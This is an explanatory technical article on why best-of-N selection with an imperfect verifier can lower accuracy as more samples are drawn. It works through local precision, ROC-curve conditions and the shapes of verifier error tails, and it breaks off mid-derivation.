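# Why the top-scored sample can become more likely a false positive as more samples are drawn

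## Picking the highest-scored answer, and three things that can go wrong

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model, called the generator, writes N candidate answers to the same question. These candidates, or samples, differ because the generator picks its words partly at random. A verifier scores each candidate, and the system submits the one with the highest score. The verifier may be a learned reward model (a network trained to predict how good an answer is), a language model acting as judge, or a suite of tests that runs candidate code. Systems still choose among parallel samples in 2026. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Malach, 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model eight attempts at each programming problem, used tests to choose among them, and essentially matched a 32-billion-parameter model on the MBPP+ benchmark.

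The method relies on answers often being easier to check than to produce, but verifiers make mistakes. Drawing more samples gives the generator more chances to produce a right answer, but also more chances to produce a wrong one that scores very well. Past some number of samples, the highest-scored answer may be wrong more often than it was with fewer.

### One question, eight answers

A teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 2 pencils to each of 23 pupils. How many pencils remain? The right answer is 60 − 46 = 14. A natural mistake is to give each pupil one pencil, which leaves 37. Suppose that a generator answers this question eight times and that a verifier scores each answer between 0 and 1 (the numbers are invented):

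| Sample | Final answer | Correct? | Verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | no | 0.40 |
| 2 | 14 | yes | 0.85 |
| 3 | 37 | no | 0.30 |
| 4 | 14 | yes | 0.90 |
| 5 | 37 | no | 0.70 |
| 6 | 14 | yes | 0.60 |
| 7 | 37 | no | 0.95 |
| 8 | 58 | no | 0.10 |

With N = 4 the system submits sample 4, which is correct, but with N = 8 it submits sample 7, which is wrong. Sample 7 is a false positive, which here means a wrong final answer that the verifier accepts or ranks first. Some papers, such as *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), use the term for a correct final answer reached by flawed reasoning.

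The base accuracy, p, is the chance that a single sample is correct. Three of the eight samples are correct, so we take p to be 3/8. Coverage is the chance that at least one of N samples is correct. For independent samples it equals 1 − (1 − p)^N, or 85 percent at N = 4 and 98 percent at N = 8. Coverage always grows with N, since an extra sample cannot remove a correct answer from the pool. Selection accuracy, A(N), is the chance that the answer best-of-N submits is correct. It cannot exceed coverage, and it equals coverage only if the verifier always gives a correct answer the highest score when the pool contains one.

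To describe a verifier's mistakes it helps to turn the score into a yes or no. Pick a threshold and accept every answer that scores at or above it. The true positive rate is then the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The eight pencil answers give these values:

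| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/3 | 5/5 | 38% |
| 0.50 | 3/3 | 2/5 | 60% |
| 0.80 | 2/3 | 1/5 | 67% |
| 0.92 | 0/3 | 1/5 | 0% |

By Bayes' rule, precision equals pT / (pT + (1 − p)F), where T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. At a threshold of 0.80, that is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.125), or two thirds. Hard questions are risky because when p is small, there are so many wrong answers that even a low false positive rate lets many through.

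The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the verifier's acceptance threshold changes. Its top-right corner is the lenient end, where the verifier accepts everything, and its bottom-left corner is the strict end, where it accepts almost nothing. The highest of many scores is nearly always a very high score, so best-of-N with a large N depends on the strict end. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that for any given question, A(N) depends on the generator and verifier only through the base accuracy and this curve. Two verifiers can look equally good over most of the curve and still differ badly at the strict end.

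### The decline in school maths

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI gave an early report of falling accuracy in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The paper introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school maths problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family to write solutions, drew 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a verifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time the system normally drew 100 solutions and submitted the one with the highest score. With the full training set, the small model plus verifier slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once.

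Cobbe and colleagues then varied the number of solutions per test problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions, then began to fall. They suggested that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefit of searching. The generator never sees the scores, so its solutions aren't optimized to fool the verifier. The search selects these solutions because it keeps whichever one scored highest, whether or not the score is deserved.

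Other results in the same paper fit this explanation. A small verifier still did well with a much larger generator. The researchers took this as a sign that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse heuristics, which are easy to satisfy by accident. The verifier had also trained on 100 solutions per problem, so a search through many more probably turned up kinds of mistake that were rare or absent in its training data. Letting several top-scored solutions vote on the final answer also helped, and it worked best with the top three to five out of 100 solutions and roughly the top 30 out of 3,200. A lone wrong answer at the top loses such a vote, but voting would also help against ordinary noise in the scores, so this result is weaker support than it looks.

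The explanation doesn't say when the risk of meeting a misleading solution should start to lower accuracy. That risk grows with every sample, including the first 400, yet accuracy rose over that range. The measured curve is also an average over many problems, so accuracy may have been rising on some of them while it fell on others. Gao and colleagues later showed that the quality of the answer a reward model scores highest can rise and then fall in a similar way, so the pattern is not limited to school maths.

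### Overstatement, plateau and decline

Discussions of best-of-N often merge three claims: that the winning score overstates the winner's quality, that accuracy plateaus below coverage, and that accuracy, A(N), declines as N grows. Only a decline makes extra samples harmful. The other two are much more common, and people sometimes cite them as evidence of a decline.

The highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the true value. This is the winner's curse, which the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell described in 1971 for auctions of oil rights. Several companies estimate what the same tract is worth, each with some error, and the company that overestimates the most tends to bid the most, win the tract and lose money on it.

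Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the same thing happens to anyone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one, even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. Call the option with the highest estimate W and the option with the highest true value B. W's estimate is at least as high as B's, and W's true value is no higher than B's. So W's overstatement, its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as B's. B's overstatement averages zero because its estimate is unbiased. W's average overstatement therefore cannot be below zero, and it is above zero whenever noise sometimes makes the wrong option win.

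In the simplest case, all the options have the same true value and the estimates have normally distributed errors. Smith and Winkler found that the winner's estimate is then too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise with three options, and 1.54 with ten. The overstatement grows with the number of options, but the choice doesn't get worse, because all the options are equally good.

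The winning estimate can also be too high when the choice is usually correct. Suppose three options have true values spaced one noise standard deviation apart. The decision maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time, but the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average. (The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*; the original paper had 0.22 because of a simulation error.) The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring, and that the choice itself may be sound.

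An example with varying quality brings this closer to best-of-N. Suppose that the true quality of a sample follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), that the verifier's noise does too, and that the score is their sum. Quality and noise contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is quality and half is noise. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, state the general rule for normal distributions: the winner keeps a fixed share of its measured lead, equal to the variance of quality divided by the variance of quality plus noise. With equal variances the share is one half. The expected values are then:

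| N | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Overstatement | Best true quality in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the winner's score from about 3.5 to 5.4 and its true quality from about 1.8 to 2.7. The true quality and the amount by which the score overstates it both grow by about half. The quality gap between the winner and the best sample in the pool also widens, from 0.7 to 1.1, so choosing by the verifier's score loses more of the quality available. Drawing more samples is still worthwhile if one ignores the extra compute.

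The same conclusion holds when answers are judged right or wrong instead of on a sliding scale. If an answer counts as correct when its quality exceeds 1, the base accuracy is 16 percent. An answer with a score of 3.5 then has about an 86 percent chance of being correct, and one with a score of 5.4 has about a 99 percent chance. In this model, A(N) rises towards 1 as N grows, even though the scores become increasingly inflated.

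In practice, the winner's real lead can be a tiny share of its measured lead. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions, four versions at a time, and picked the version that scored best on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the winner's lead over the average version on fresh items was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured lead, depending on the setting. Even at 1 percent, picking the winner does slightly better on average than picking at random. A large gap between scores and real quality therefore doesn't show that real quality is declining. Detecting a decline requires checking the quality of the submitted answers at several values of N.

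A plateau has a different cause. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and one in ten wrong ones, the base accuracy is 20 percent, and the system chooses at random among the programs that pass. Out of 100 programs, 20 correct ones and 8 wrong ones pass on average, so precision is 20/28, or 71 percent. With ten samples, coverage is 89 percent and A(N) is 69 percent. With a hundred, coverage is nearly 100 percent and A(N) is 71 percent. Accuracy levels off in this example but never falls, because more samples add correct and wrong programs to the accepted pile in the same proportion and the tests can't distinguish between them.

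Plateaus like this are common. *FineVerify* (2026) compared ways of choosing among attempts at difficult web-search questions. Best-of-N with one overall score per attempt improved early and then levelled off or grew slowly. With a more careful verifier, which checked each attempt against a list of sub-questions and required evidence, accuracy rose from 49.5 percent with one attempt to 70.0 percent with sixteen and was still improving. The coarse scores were therefore missing right answers that were among the attempts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) also reports a significant gap on competition maths between the accuracy of a model's own choices and the accuracy that a perfect chooser would reach. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most real uses lack a verifier that could close such a gap, because a finite test suite or a learned reward model will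 let some wrong answers through. Coverage is then a poor predictor of how often a system returns a right answer, though that alone is no reason to draw fewer samples.

Accuracy can fall only if the answers with the very highest scores are right less often than answers that score a little lower. This doesn't happen in the normal-noise example, where a higher score always means a better chance of being right, or with the test suite, where all the programs that pass are equally likely to be correct. It does happen in the pencil question, where precision climbs to 67 percent as the threshold rises to 0.80 but drops to zero at 0.92. Going from four samples to eight moves the winner's score across that drop. Since accuracy on GSM8K fell after 400 samples, the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues must have had the same pattern on at least some of the problems.

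## The exact condition under which more samples lower accuracy

Best-of-N uses the verifier's scores only to rank samples, so its accuracy on a question depends on where the winning sample tends to fall in that ranking and how often answers at that position are correct. Formulas for both give the exact condition under which accuracy declines as more samples are drawn.

### Accuracy as an average over ranks

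An answer's rank u is the share of the generator's answers to the same question that score lower, so an answer at rank 0.99 outscores 99 percent of them. Local precision, Q(u), is the share of answers at rank u that are correct. A random sample is equally likely to have any rank, so the unweighted average of Q(u) over all ranks is the base accuracy p.

Suppose that one of N independent samples lands at rank u. It wins if the other N − 1 samples all land lower. Each does so with probability u, so together they do so with probability u^(N−1). Any of the N samples could be the one at rank u, which multiplies the result by N. The winner's rank therefore has density N·u^(N−1), and selection accuracy is the average of local precision under that density:

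A(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, build their analysis on this formula and credit it to earlier work by Khalaf and colleagues. With one sample the density is flat. As N grows, the weight moves towards the top:

| N | Winner's average rank | Winner in top 10% | Winner in top 1% | Winner in top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
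| 10 | 0.909 | 65% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.990 | over 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | over 99% | over 99% | 63% |

As N grows, A(N) approaches the local precision at the very top of the ranking. Rescaling the scores, for example by doubling them all or stretching the high ones, doesn't change A(N) because the order stays the same.

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the formula that estimates A(N) from a pool of M scored samples whose correctness is known. The samples are sorted from highest score to lowest, and N of them are picked at random. Sample i has the highest score among those picked if it is picked and the other N − 1 all come from the M − i samples below it. The probability of this is C(M−i, N−1) / C(M, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The estimate of A(N) is the sum of these probabilities over the correct samples.

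The eight answers to the pencil question make a small test. In order of score, the correct answers are in second, third and fifth place, and the formula gives:

| N | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 36% | 25% | 13% | 0% |

Accuracy is higher with two or three samples than with one. Beyond three, a random selection is increasingly likely to include the wrong answer that scored 0.95, and a selection of all eight always includes it. A pool of eight is far too small for a real estimate because its top eighth is a single answer. Hosseini and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem to estimate accuracy with 64.

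### What one more sample adds

Drawing one more sample after the first N changes the submitted answer only if the new sample outranks the current winner. When it does, the chance of being correct changes by the difference in local precision between the two ranks.

Split that difference into many small steps along the ranking. The step at rank u counts only if the current winner lies below u and the new sample lies above it. The first has probability u^N and the second has probability 1 − u. Adding up all the steps gives the gain from one more sample:

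A(N+1) − A(N) = ∫₀¹ u^N (1 − u) dQ(u)

Here dQ(u) is the change in local precision at rank u, positive where precision rises and negative where it falls. The weight u^N (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N+1), or roughly 1 − 1/N. A change well below that rank has little effect because the current top-scored sample almost certainly ranks above it already, and a change well above that rank has little effect because the new sample is unlikely to reach it. At N = 100, the weight at rank 0.99 is about four times the weight at 0.999 and about 1,400 times the weight at 0.9.

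Since the weight is never negative, an extra sample can lower the accuracy A(N) only if dQ(u) is negative somewhere, that is, if local precision falls at some point as the rank rises. Heavy-tailed scoring errors, mistakes that the verifier shares with the generator, and rare wrong answers with very high scores can all cause such a fall.

Accuracy can decline only if local precision falls somewhere in the ranking, but such a fall isn't always enough. Suppose precision is 0.5 in the bottom half of the ranking, 0.4 in the next tenth, and 0.9 above that. Going from N to N+1 samples then raises accuracy by 0.2·0.6^N − 0.05·0.5^N, which is positive for every N because the rise in precision outweighs the earlier dip. If precision is still falling at the very top of the ranking, accuracy must eventually fall too, but the decline may not start until N is enormous.

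More generally, Gui and colleagues proved that A(N) cannot change direction more often than Q(u) does. If local precision rises to a single peak and then falls, accuracy has at most one peak, so once an extra sample fails to raise accuracy, no later sample will raise it.

The same formulas hold for average accuracy over many questions if local precision is averaged over them too. The average can have several peaks even when each question has only one, for example when easy questions peak early and hard ones late. A pause in the average curve is then a poor guide to when to stop sampling. In the GSM8K results of Cobbe and colleagues, accuracy began to fall after 400 solutions, which the formulas imply is probably because average local precision was falling around the top 0.25% of ranks.

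### A worked example

Divide the ranking for one question into three bands. Local precision is 0.3 in the bottom 90 percent of ranks, 0.9 in the next 9.9 percent, and 0.2 in the top 0.1 percent. The winner falls in the bottom band with probability 0.9^N, in the middle band with probability 0.999^N − 0.9^N, and in the top band with probability 1 − 0.999^N. Multiplying each probability by the band's precision and adding gives:

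A(N) = 0.2 + 0.7·0.999^N − 0.6·0.9^N

| N | Winner in bottom band | Winner in middle band | Winner in top band | A(N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 35% | 64% | 1% | 0.68 |
| 43 | 1% | 95% | 4% | 0.864 |
| 100 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.20 |

Precision rises by 0.6 at rank 0.9 and falls by 0.7 at rank 0.999. By the gain formula, adding a sample to N changes accuracy by 0.06·0.9^N − 0.0007·0.999^N. The benefit of escaping the bottom band shrinks by a tenth with every sample, while the loss from reaching the top band shrinks by only a thousandth. The two are equal between N = 42 and N = 43, so accuracy peaks at 43 samples and then falls, and with 10,000 samples it is lower than with one.

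The flaw is easy to miss because 89 percent of the answers in the top tenth of the ranking are correct. Tests with small N don't reveal it either. Gui and colleagues showed that if two verifiers differ only in the top share δ of ranks, their accuracies can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. With δ = 0.001, this limit is about 1 percentage point at N = 10 and 63 points at N = 1,000.

Accuracy can fall with more samples even if the very highest-scoring answers are always correct. In this example, if that were true of the top-scoring one in a million answers, accuracy would still drop after 43 samples, then rise again once N reached the millions.

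Gui and colleagues found the same link between local precision and declining accuracy in a controlled experiment with a real reward model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems, and the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored every answer twice, once with its question and once without. With the question included, the top 1 percent of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average, and accuracy showed no statistically clear decline as more samples were drawn. Without the question, the top 1 percent were correct 3.1 points less often than average, and accuracy peaked at four samples and had dropped by 6.0 points at 256.

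When the researchers hid the question's text but kept the usual chat format, the clear decline disappeared. The change of format, rather than the missing question, could explain at least part of the failure. Either way, the experiment shows that changing how the verifier processes its input can reverse the order of the top-scored samples.

### The same condition on the ROC curve

Dorner and colleagues derived selection accuracy from the ROC curve instead. Best-of-N fails when a wrong answer wins. Consider a wrong answer that a share F of the wrong answers outscore. If the verifier's threshold sat exactly there, its false positive rate would be F and its true positive rate would be T(F). The share of all answers below that point is

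ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

The first term counts wrong answers and the second counts correct ones. Our wrong answer wins if the other N − 1 samples all land below it, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Averaging over the wrong answers, and allowing for N samples that are each wrong with probability 1 − p, gives:

A(N) = 1 − (1 − p) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

For a perfect verifier T(F) is always 1, and the formula reduces to coverage.

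The slope of the ROC curve connects this formula to local precision, the fraction of answers scored at the threshold that are correct. Lowering the threshold slightly admits a few more correct answers and a few more wrong ones. The slope, m, is the share of all correct answers this adds divided by the share of all wrong answers it adds. If p is the fraction of all answers that are correct, Bayes' rule gives a local precision of pm / (pm + 1 − p), which increases with m.

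A concave ROC curve is steepest at the strict end and flattens to the right, so local precision never falls as the score rises. Dorner and colleagues proved that A(N) never falls for such a curve, which restates the condition on Q(u) in terms of the ROC curve. In the three-band example, the slope is about 0.45 at the strict end, then 16, then 0.76. The rise from 0.45 to 16 makes the curve non-concave, which allows A(N) to fall.

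The slope at the bottom-left corner also determines the limit of accuracy as N grows. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, accuracy tends to pm / (pm + 1 − p), where p is the accuracy of a single sample. This limit equals p when m is 1 and is lower than p when m is less than 1. If some fraction of the correct answers outscores every wrong answer, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy tends to 1. Rejection sampling draws answers until one clears a fixed threshold, and Dorner and colleagues found that its accuracy tends to the same limit as that threshold becomes stricter.

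Drawing a second sample adds p(1 − p)(2·AUROC − 1) to accuracy, where AUROC is the area under the whole ROC curve, which equals the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. This gain therefore depends on how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones on average, unlike the effect of drawing thousands of samples, which depends on the strict end of the curve.

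Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers. The verifier reasoned about an answer and then scored it from 0 to 10. In most tests, the researchers averaged the scores from five such runs. For each of a few questions, they collected 1,000 scored responses, estimated the ROC curve, and compared the predicted accuracy with the accuracy of simulated best-of-N runs. The two were very close, but the simulations reused the responses behind the ROC estimates, so the match is stronger evidence that the formula is correct than that it can predict accuracy on new data.

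On one GSM8K question with a 1.7-billion-parameter generator, the verifiers gave almost identical accuracy up to N = 3 samples and then diverged. Their ROC curves were similar at the lenient end but had different slopes at the strict end. Dorner and colleagues then ran the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets with verifiers of 4 billion and 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the two verifiers again performed the same with few samples, but a noticeable gap opened with more. This gap does not by itself show that either verifier's accuracy fell. The researchers also proved that accuracy at large N cannot be extrapolated from accuracy at small N.

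### Verifiers that only accept or reject

Some verifiers, such as test suites, give no ranking beyond yes or no. Suppose the system picks at random among the accepted samples, and let s = pT + (1 − p)F be the chance that the verifier accepts a given sample. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of submitting a correct answer as:

A(N) = (pT / s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is precision, and the second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample. Iyengar counts it as a failure when the verifier rejects every sample. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so accuracy levels off at the precision. The test suite described earlier passed 28 of 100 programs on average, so s is 0.28. Each extra sample removes 28 percent of the remaining gap, and after ten samples less than 4 percent of the original gap is left.

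An accept/reject verifier has only two score levels, with rejected answers below accepted ones. If it accepts correct answers more readily than wrong ones, local precision is higher at the accepted level, so drawing more samples does not lower accuracy. Accuracy also does not decline in a system that submits a random sample when the verifier rejects everything, unless the verifier's false positive rate exceeds its true positive rate.

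*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses a system that keeps drawing samples until the verifier accepts one. The paper's formula for the system's accuracy, in the same symbols, is p + p(1 − p)(T − F)/s, which is another way of writing precision. The gain over a single sample is proportional to T − F, which statisticians call Youden's index, so a verifier that accepts right and wrong answers equally often gives no gain, however long the system keeps drawing.

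When accuracy plateaus, the system can save compute by stopping once the verifier accepts a sample, because further samples cannot improve the expected result. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program gave nearly the same success rate as using the whole budget, with 5 to 25 percent less compute.

All this depends on the error rates staying fixed as N grows. They do for a test suite, because the standard for passing doesn't depend on N. When best-of-N takes the highest of many graded scores, a larger N acts like a stricter threshold, so the error rates change. Iyengar covers this case with a second formula, which groups the scores into bins. If R(b) is the share of samples in bin b or lower, the highest occupied bin is b with probability R(b)^N − R(b−1)^N. Multiplying this by the precision of the bin and adding over all bins gives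 A(N). The formula allows for ties, which the system breaks at random. As N grows, A(N) approaches the precision of the top bin. Both of Iyengar's formulas assume that samples are independent, so they may be inaccurate for a generator that often repeats itself.

An experiment by Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, shows how far even random errors can lower the plateau. Hou took 512 GSM8K questions, drew 32 answers to each from a 1-billion-parameter model, and selected among them with an exact answer checker. Hou then flipped a fixed share of the checker's verdicts at random:

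| How the system chooses among 32 samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One sample, no selection | 20.9% |
| Exact verdicts | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Check of answer format only | 21.3% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |

When every verdict is correct, accuracy equals coverage. Flipping one verdict in ten removes 43 percent of the possible gain over a single sample, and flipping three in ten removes 86 percent. Hard questions account for much of the loss. If one of the 32 answers is correct, a 10 percent flip rate marks about three of the 31 wrong ones as correct, and the system picks the correct answer about 27 percent of the time. If half the answers are correct, the system picks a correct one about 90 percent of the time.

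Hou attributes the loss partly to near-ties at the top of the ranking, which affect selection more as the number of samples grows. That explanation fits graded scores better than flipped verdicts. Random flips give the verifier fixed error rates. These can make selection nearly useless, but for any flip rate below one half, the formula predicts that accuracy still rises with N towards a lower plateau. The format check did no better because it rejected few answers. In a separate test of the same model and prompt, 94 percent of answers had the right format, and most of those were wrong.

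### Why good average discrimination says little about the top ranks

People often judge verifiers by AUROC or by the share of answer pairs that they order correctly. These averages depend little on the top-ranked answers. In the three-band example, making 90 percent of the answers in the top 0.1 percent of ranks correct would raise AUROC only from 0.616 to 0.617, because those answers appear in one random pair in 500. The same change would raise accuracy at N = 1,000 from 46 to 90 percent.

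Measures that pool many questions can also overrate a verifier. A verifier can do well on them by giving higher scores to all the answers to easy questions, which doesn't help it choose between answers to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured this effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference ratings of quality.

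The correlation between the judge's scores and the ratings was 0.47 over all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variation in the scores and four fifths of the variation in the ratings was between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer gave 21.0 percent of the improvement over random choice that always choosing the best answer would give. The highest-scored answer was the best one 31.6 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random choice.

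Ties weakened selection further. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67 percent of pairs from the same prompt. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, the share of the possible improvement that it captured rose from 21 to 61 percent on 7,000 pairs, though some of those pairs were deliberately easy, which raises both figures. The judge could evidently distinguish many answers that it had scored equally. Because the study used only four candidates per prompt, it shows weak selection but cannot show a decline at large N.

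Iyengar found the same gap between pooled and separate measures for a verifier of software patches. Its AUROC was 0.79 over all the patches together and 0.75 among patches for the same issue. Iyengar's results also show that one scoring method can pick well on one set of questions and badly on another. The score came from Weaver, a system that combines the outputs of many imperfect verifiers. The generator was Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in both cases:

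| Benchmark | Highest Weaver score | Selection using yes-or-no judges |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 86–93% | about 81% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | about 43% | 46–49% with one judge call per answer |

When we choose among the answers that a judge accepts, accuracy depends on their average precision, whereas choosing the highest-scored answer makes it depend on local precision at the top, which may be higher or lower than that average. On GPQA, the more elaborate score did worse than a single call to a judge, but this result compares two ways of choosing and doesn't show that accuracy fell as N grew. Taking the highest score is often better. On the software patches, it beat every fixed threshold that Iyengar tried with two or more attempts.

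Forecasts of the accuracy of top-score selection are just as sensitive to the top of the ranking. Iyengar's model for the software patches overestimated accuracy by 5 percentage points when it used the measured extremes of the score distribution, and underestimated it by 7 points when it used the extremes of a normal distribution instead.

Average discrimination is still somewhat informative. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public collection from 2024 with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+, the top-scored eighth of the answers was correct less often than the average answer. With one of those reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two samples and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, accuracy was highest with a single random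 answer and 7.6 to 17.1 points lower with 32 samples.

For each combination, the researchers then used half of the prompts to choose a limit on N and the other half to test it, before swapping the halves. The limit gave a clear improvement in nine of the 130 tests. The share of pairs that a reward model ordered correctly predicted those nine cases with an AUROC of 0.972, almost as well as a measure based only on the top-scored answers, at 0.983. In this collection, the reward models that failed on the top-scored answers were mostly poor at ranking in general.

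A low average is therefore a useful warning, but accuracy can fall even when the average is high. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, it declined with a score that ordered 83 percent of pairs correctly. Pools of 32 answers are also too small to reveal flaws confined to the top 1 percent of ranks or less, which matter only when N is larger.

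## How the tails of the verifier's errors decide the outcome

Local precision falls at the top of the ranking when wrong answers make up a larger share of the highest scores. To help predict when this happens, a simple model treats each score as the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose correct answers have a true quality of 2, wrong answers have a true quality of 0, and half of the generator's answers are correct. A score of 10 then requires an error of 8 on a correct answer or 10 on a wrong one. Both errors are rare, and local precision at that score depends on how much rarer the larger one is.

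Let Λ(s) be the density of correct answers' scores at s divided by the density of wrong answers' scores at s. This ratio is the slope m of the ROC curve at the threshold s, so local precision is again pΛ / (pΛ + 1 − p), or Λ / (Λ + 1) when p is 0.5.

### Three error shapes

Suppose first that the errors are normal with standard deviation 1. Their density is proportional to exp(−e²/2) for an error of size e, so the ratio is

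Λ(s) = exp(s²/2 − (s − 2)²/2) = exp(2s − 2)

This ratio grows without limit as the score rises, so local precision tends to 1. At a score of 10, a correct answer is about 66 million times as likely as a wrong one.

If the errors follow a Laplace distribution with unit scale, their density is proportional to exp(−|e|) and their tails are exponential. For any score s above 2, the ratio is then exp(s − (s − 2)) = e², or about 7.4, so local precision stays at 7.4/8.4, or about 0.88, however high the score.

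Power-law tails thin out more slowly still. The Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom has density proportional to 1/(3 + e²)², which gives

Λ(s) = ((3 + s²) / (3 + (s − 2)²))²

For large s, the 2 makes hardly any difference and the ratio falls back toward 1. An error of 10 is only 2.4 times rarer than an error of 8, so a score of 10 is weak evidence that the answer is correct, and a score of 100 is almost no evidence.

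| Score | Precision, normal errors | Precision, exponential-type errors | Precision, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 5 | over 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 20 | over 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 100 | over 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

Putting these precisions into the integral for A(N) gives the selection accuracy:

| N | Normal errors | Exponential-type errors | Power-law errors |
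|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% | 86% |
| 100 | over 99% | 88% | 78% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 88% | 66% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 88% | 58% |

With power-law errors, accuracy peaks at about ten samples and then gradually falls towards the accuracy of a single random answer. With exponential-type errors, accuracy at ten samples is within half a percentage point of its plateau. The three verifiers have similar accuracy when few samples are drawn.

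Gui and colleagues proved a general version of this result for errors that don't depend on quality, where quality has an upper limit. The outcome depends on the slope of the negative logarithm of the error density far out in the upper tail. If that slope keeps growing, as it does for normal errors, the top-scored answers approach the best quality available. If it settles at a positive constant, their quality levels off between the average and the best. If it shrinks to zero, their quality returns to the average of a random sample. This last case includes the Student t, Pareto and log-normal distributions, which are all heavy-tailed, meaning that their tails shrink more slowly than any exponential.

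In the middle case, the height of the plateau depends on how large the errors are compared with the gap between correct and wrong answers. Doubling the scale of the exponential-type errors in the example lowers the plateau from 88 to 73 percent.

Gui and colleagues also found that, in this model, if the logarithm of the error density is concave, local precision never falls, whatever the mix of good and bad answers. For any other error density, local precision falls for some pair of quality levels. Normal and exponential-type errors meet the concavity condition, but power-law errors do not.

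The decline may lie far beyond any realistic number of samples. For Student t errors with ν degrees of freedom, the remaining advantage over a random answer eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν). At N = 512 samples, that factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. This matches the researchers' simulations, which drew up to 512 samples at six levels of correlation between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. Quality declined at all six levels when the errors had 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, but was still rising at 512 samples when they had 30. A higher correlation made the decline later and smaller.

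The number of degrees of freedom also largely determines where the peak falls. With a gap of 1 between correct and wrong answers and p = 0.5, Gui and colleagues calculated that the best N is 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three, and 22 to 24 for five. Tripling the size of the noise hardly changed these values.

### Wider scores for wrong answers

Accuracy can also fall when no tail is heavy. Suppose that correct answers' scores are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers' scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The ratio becomes

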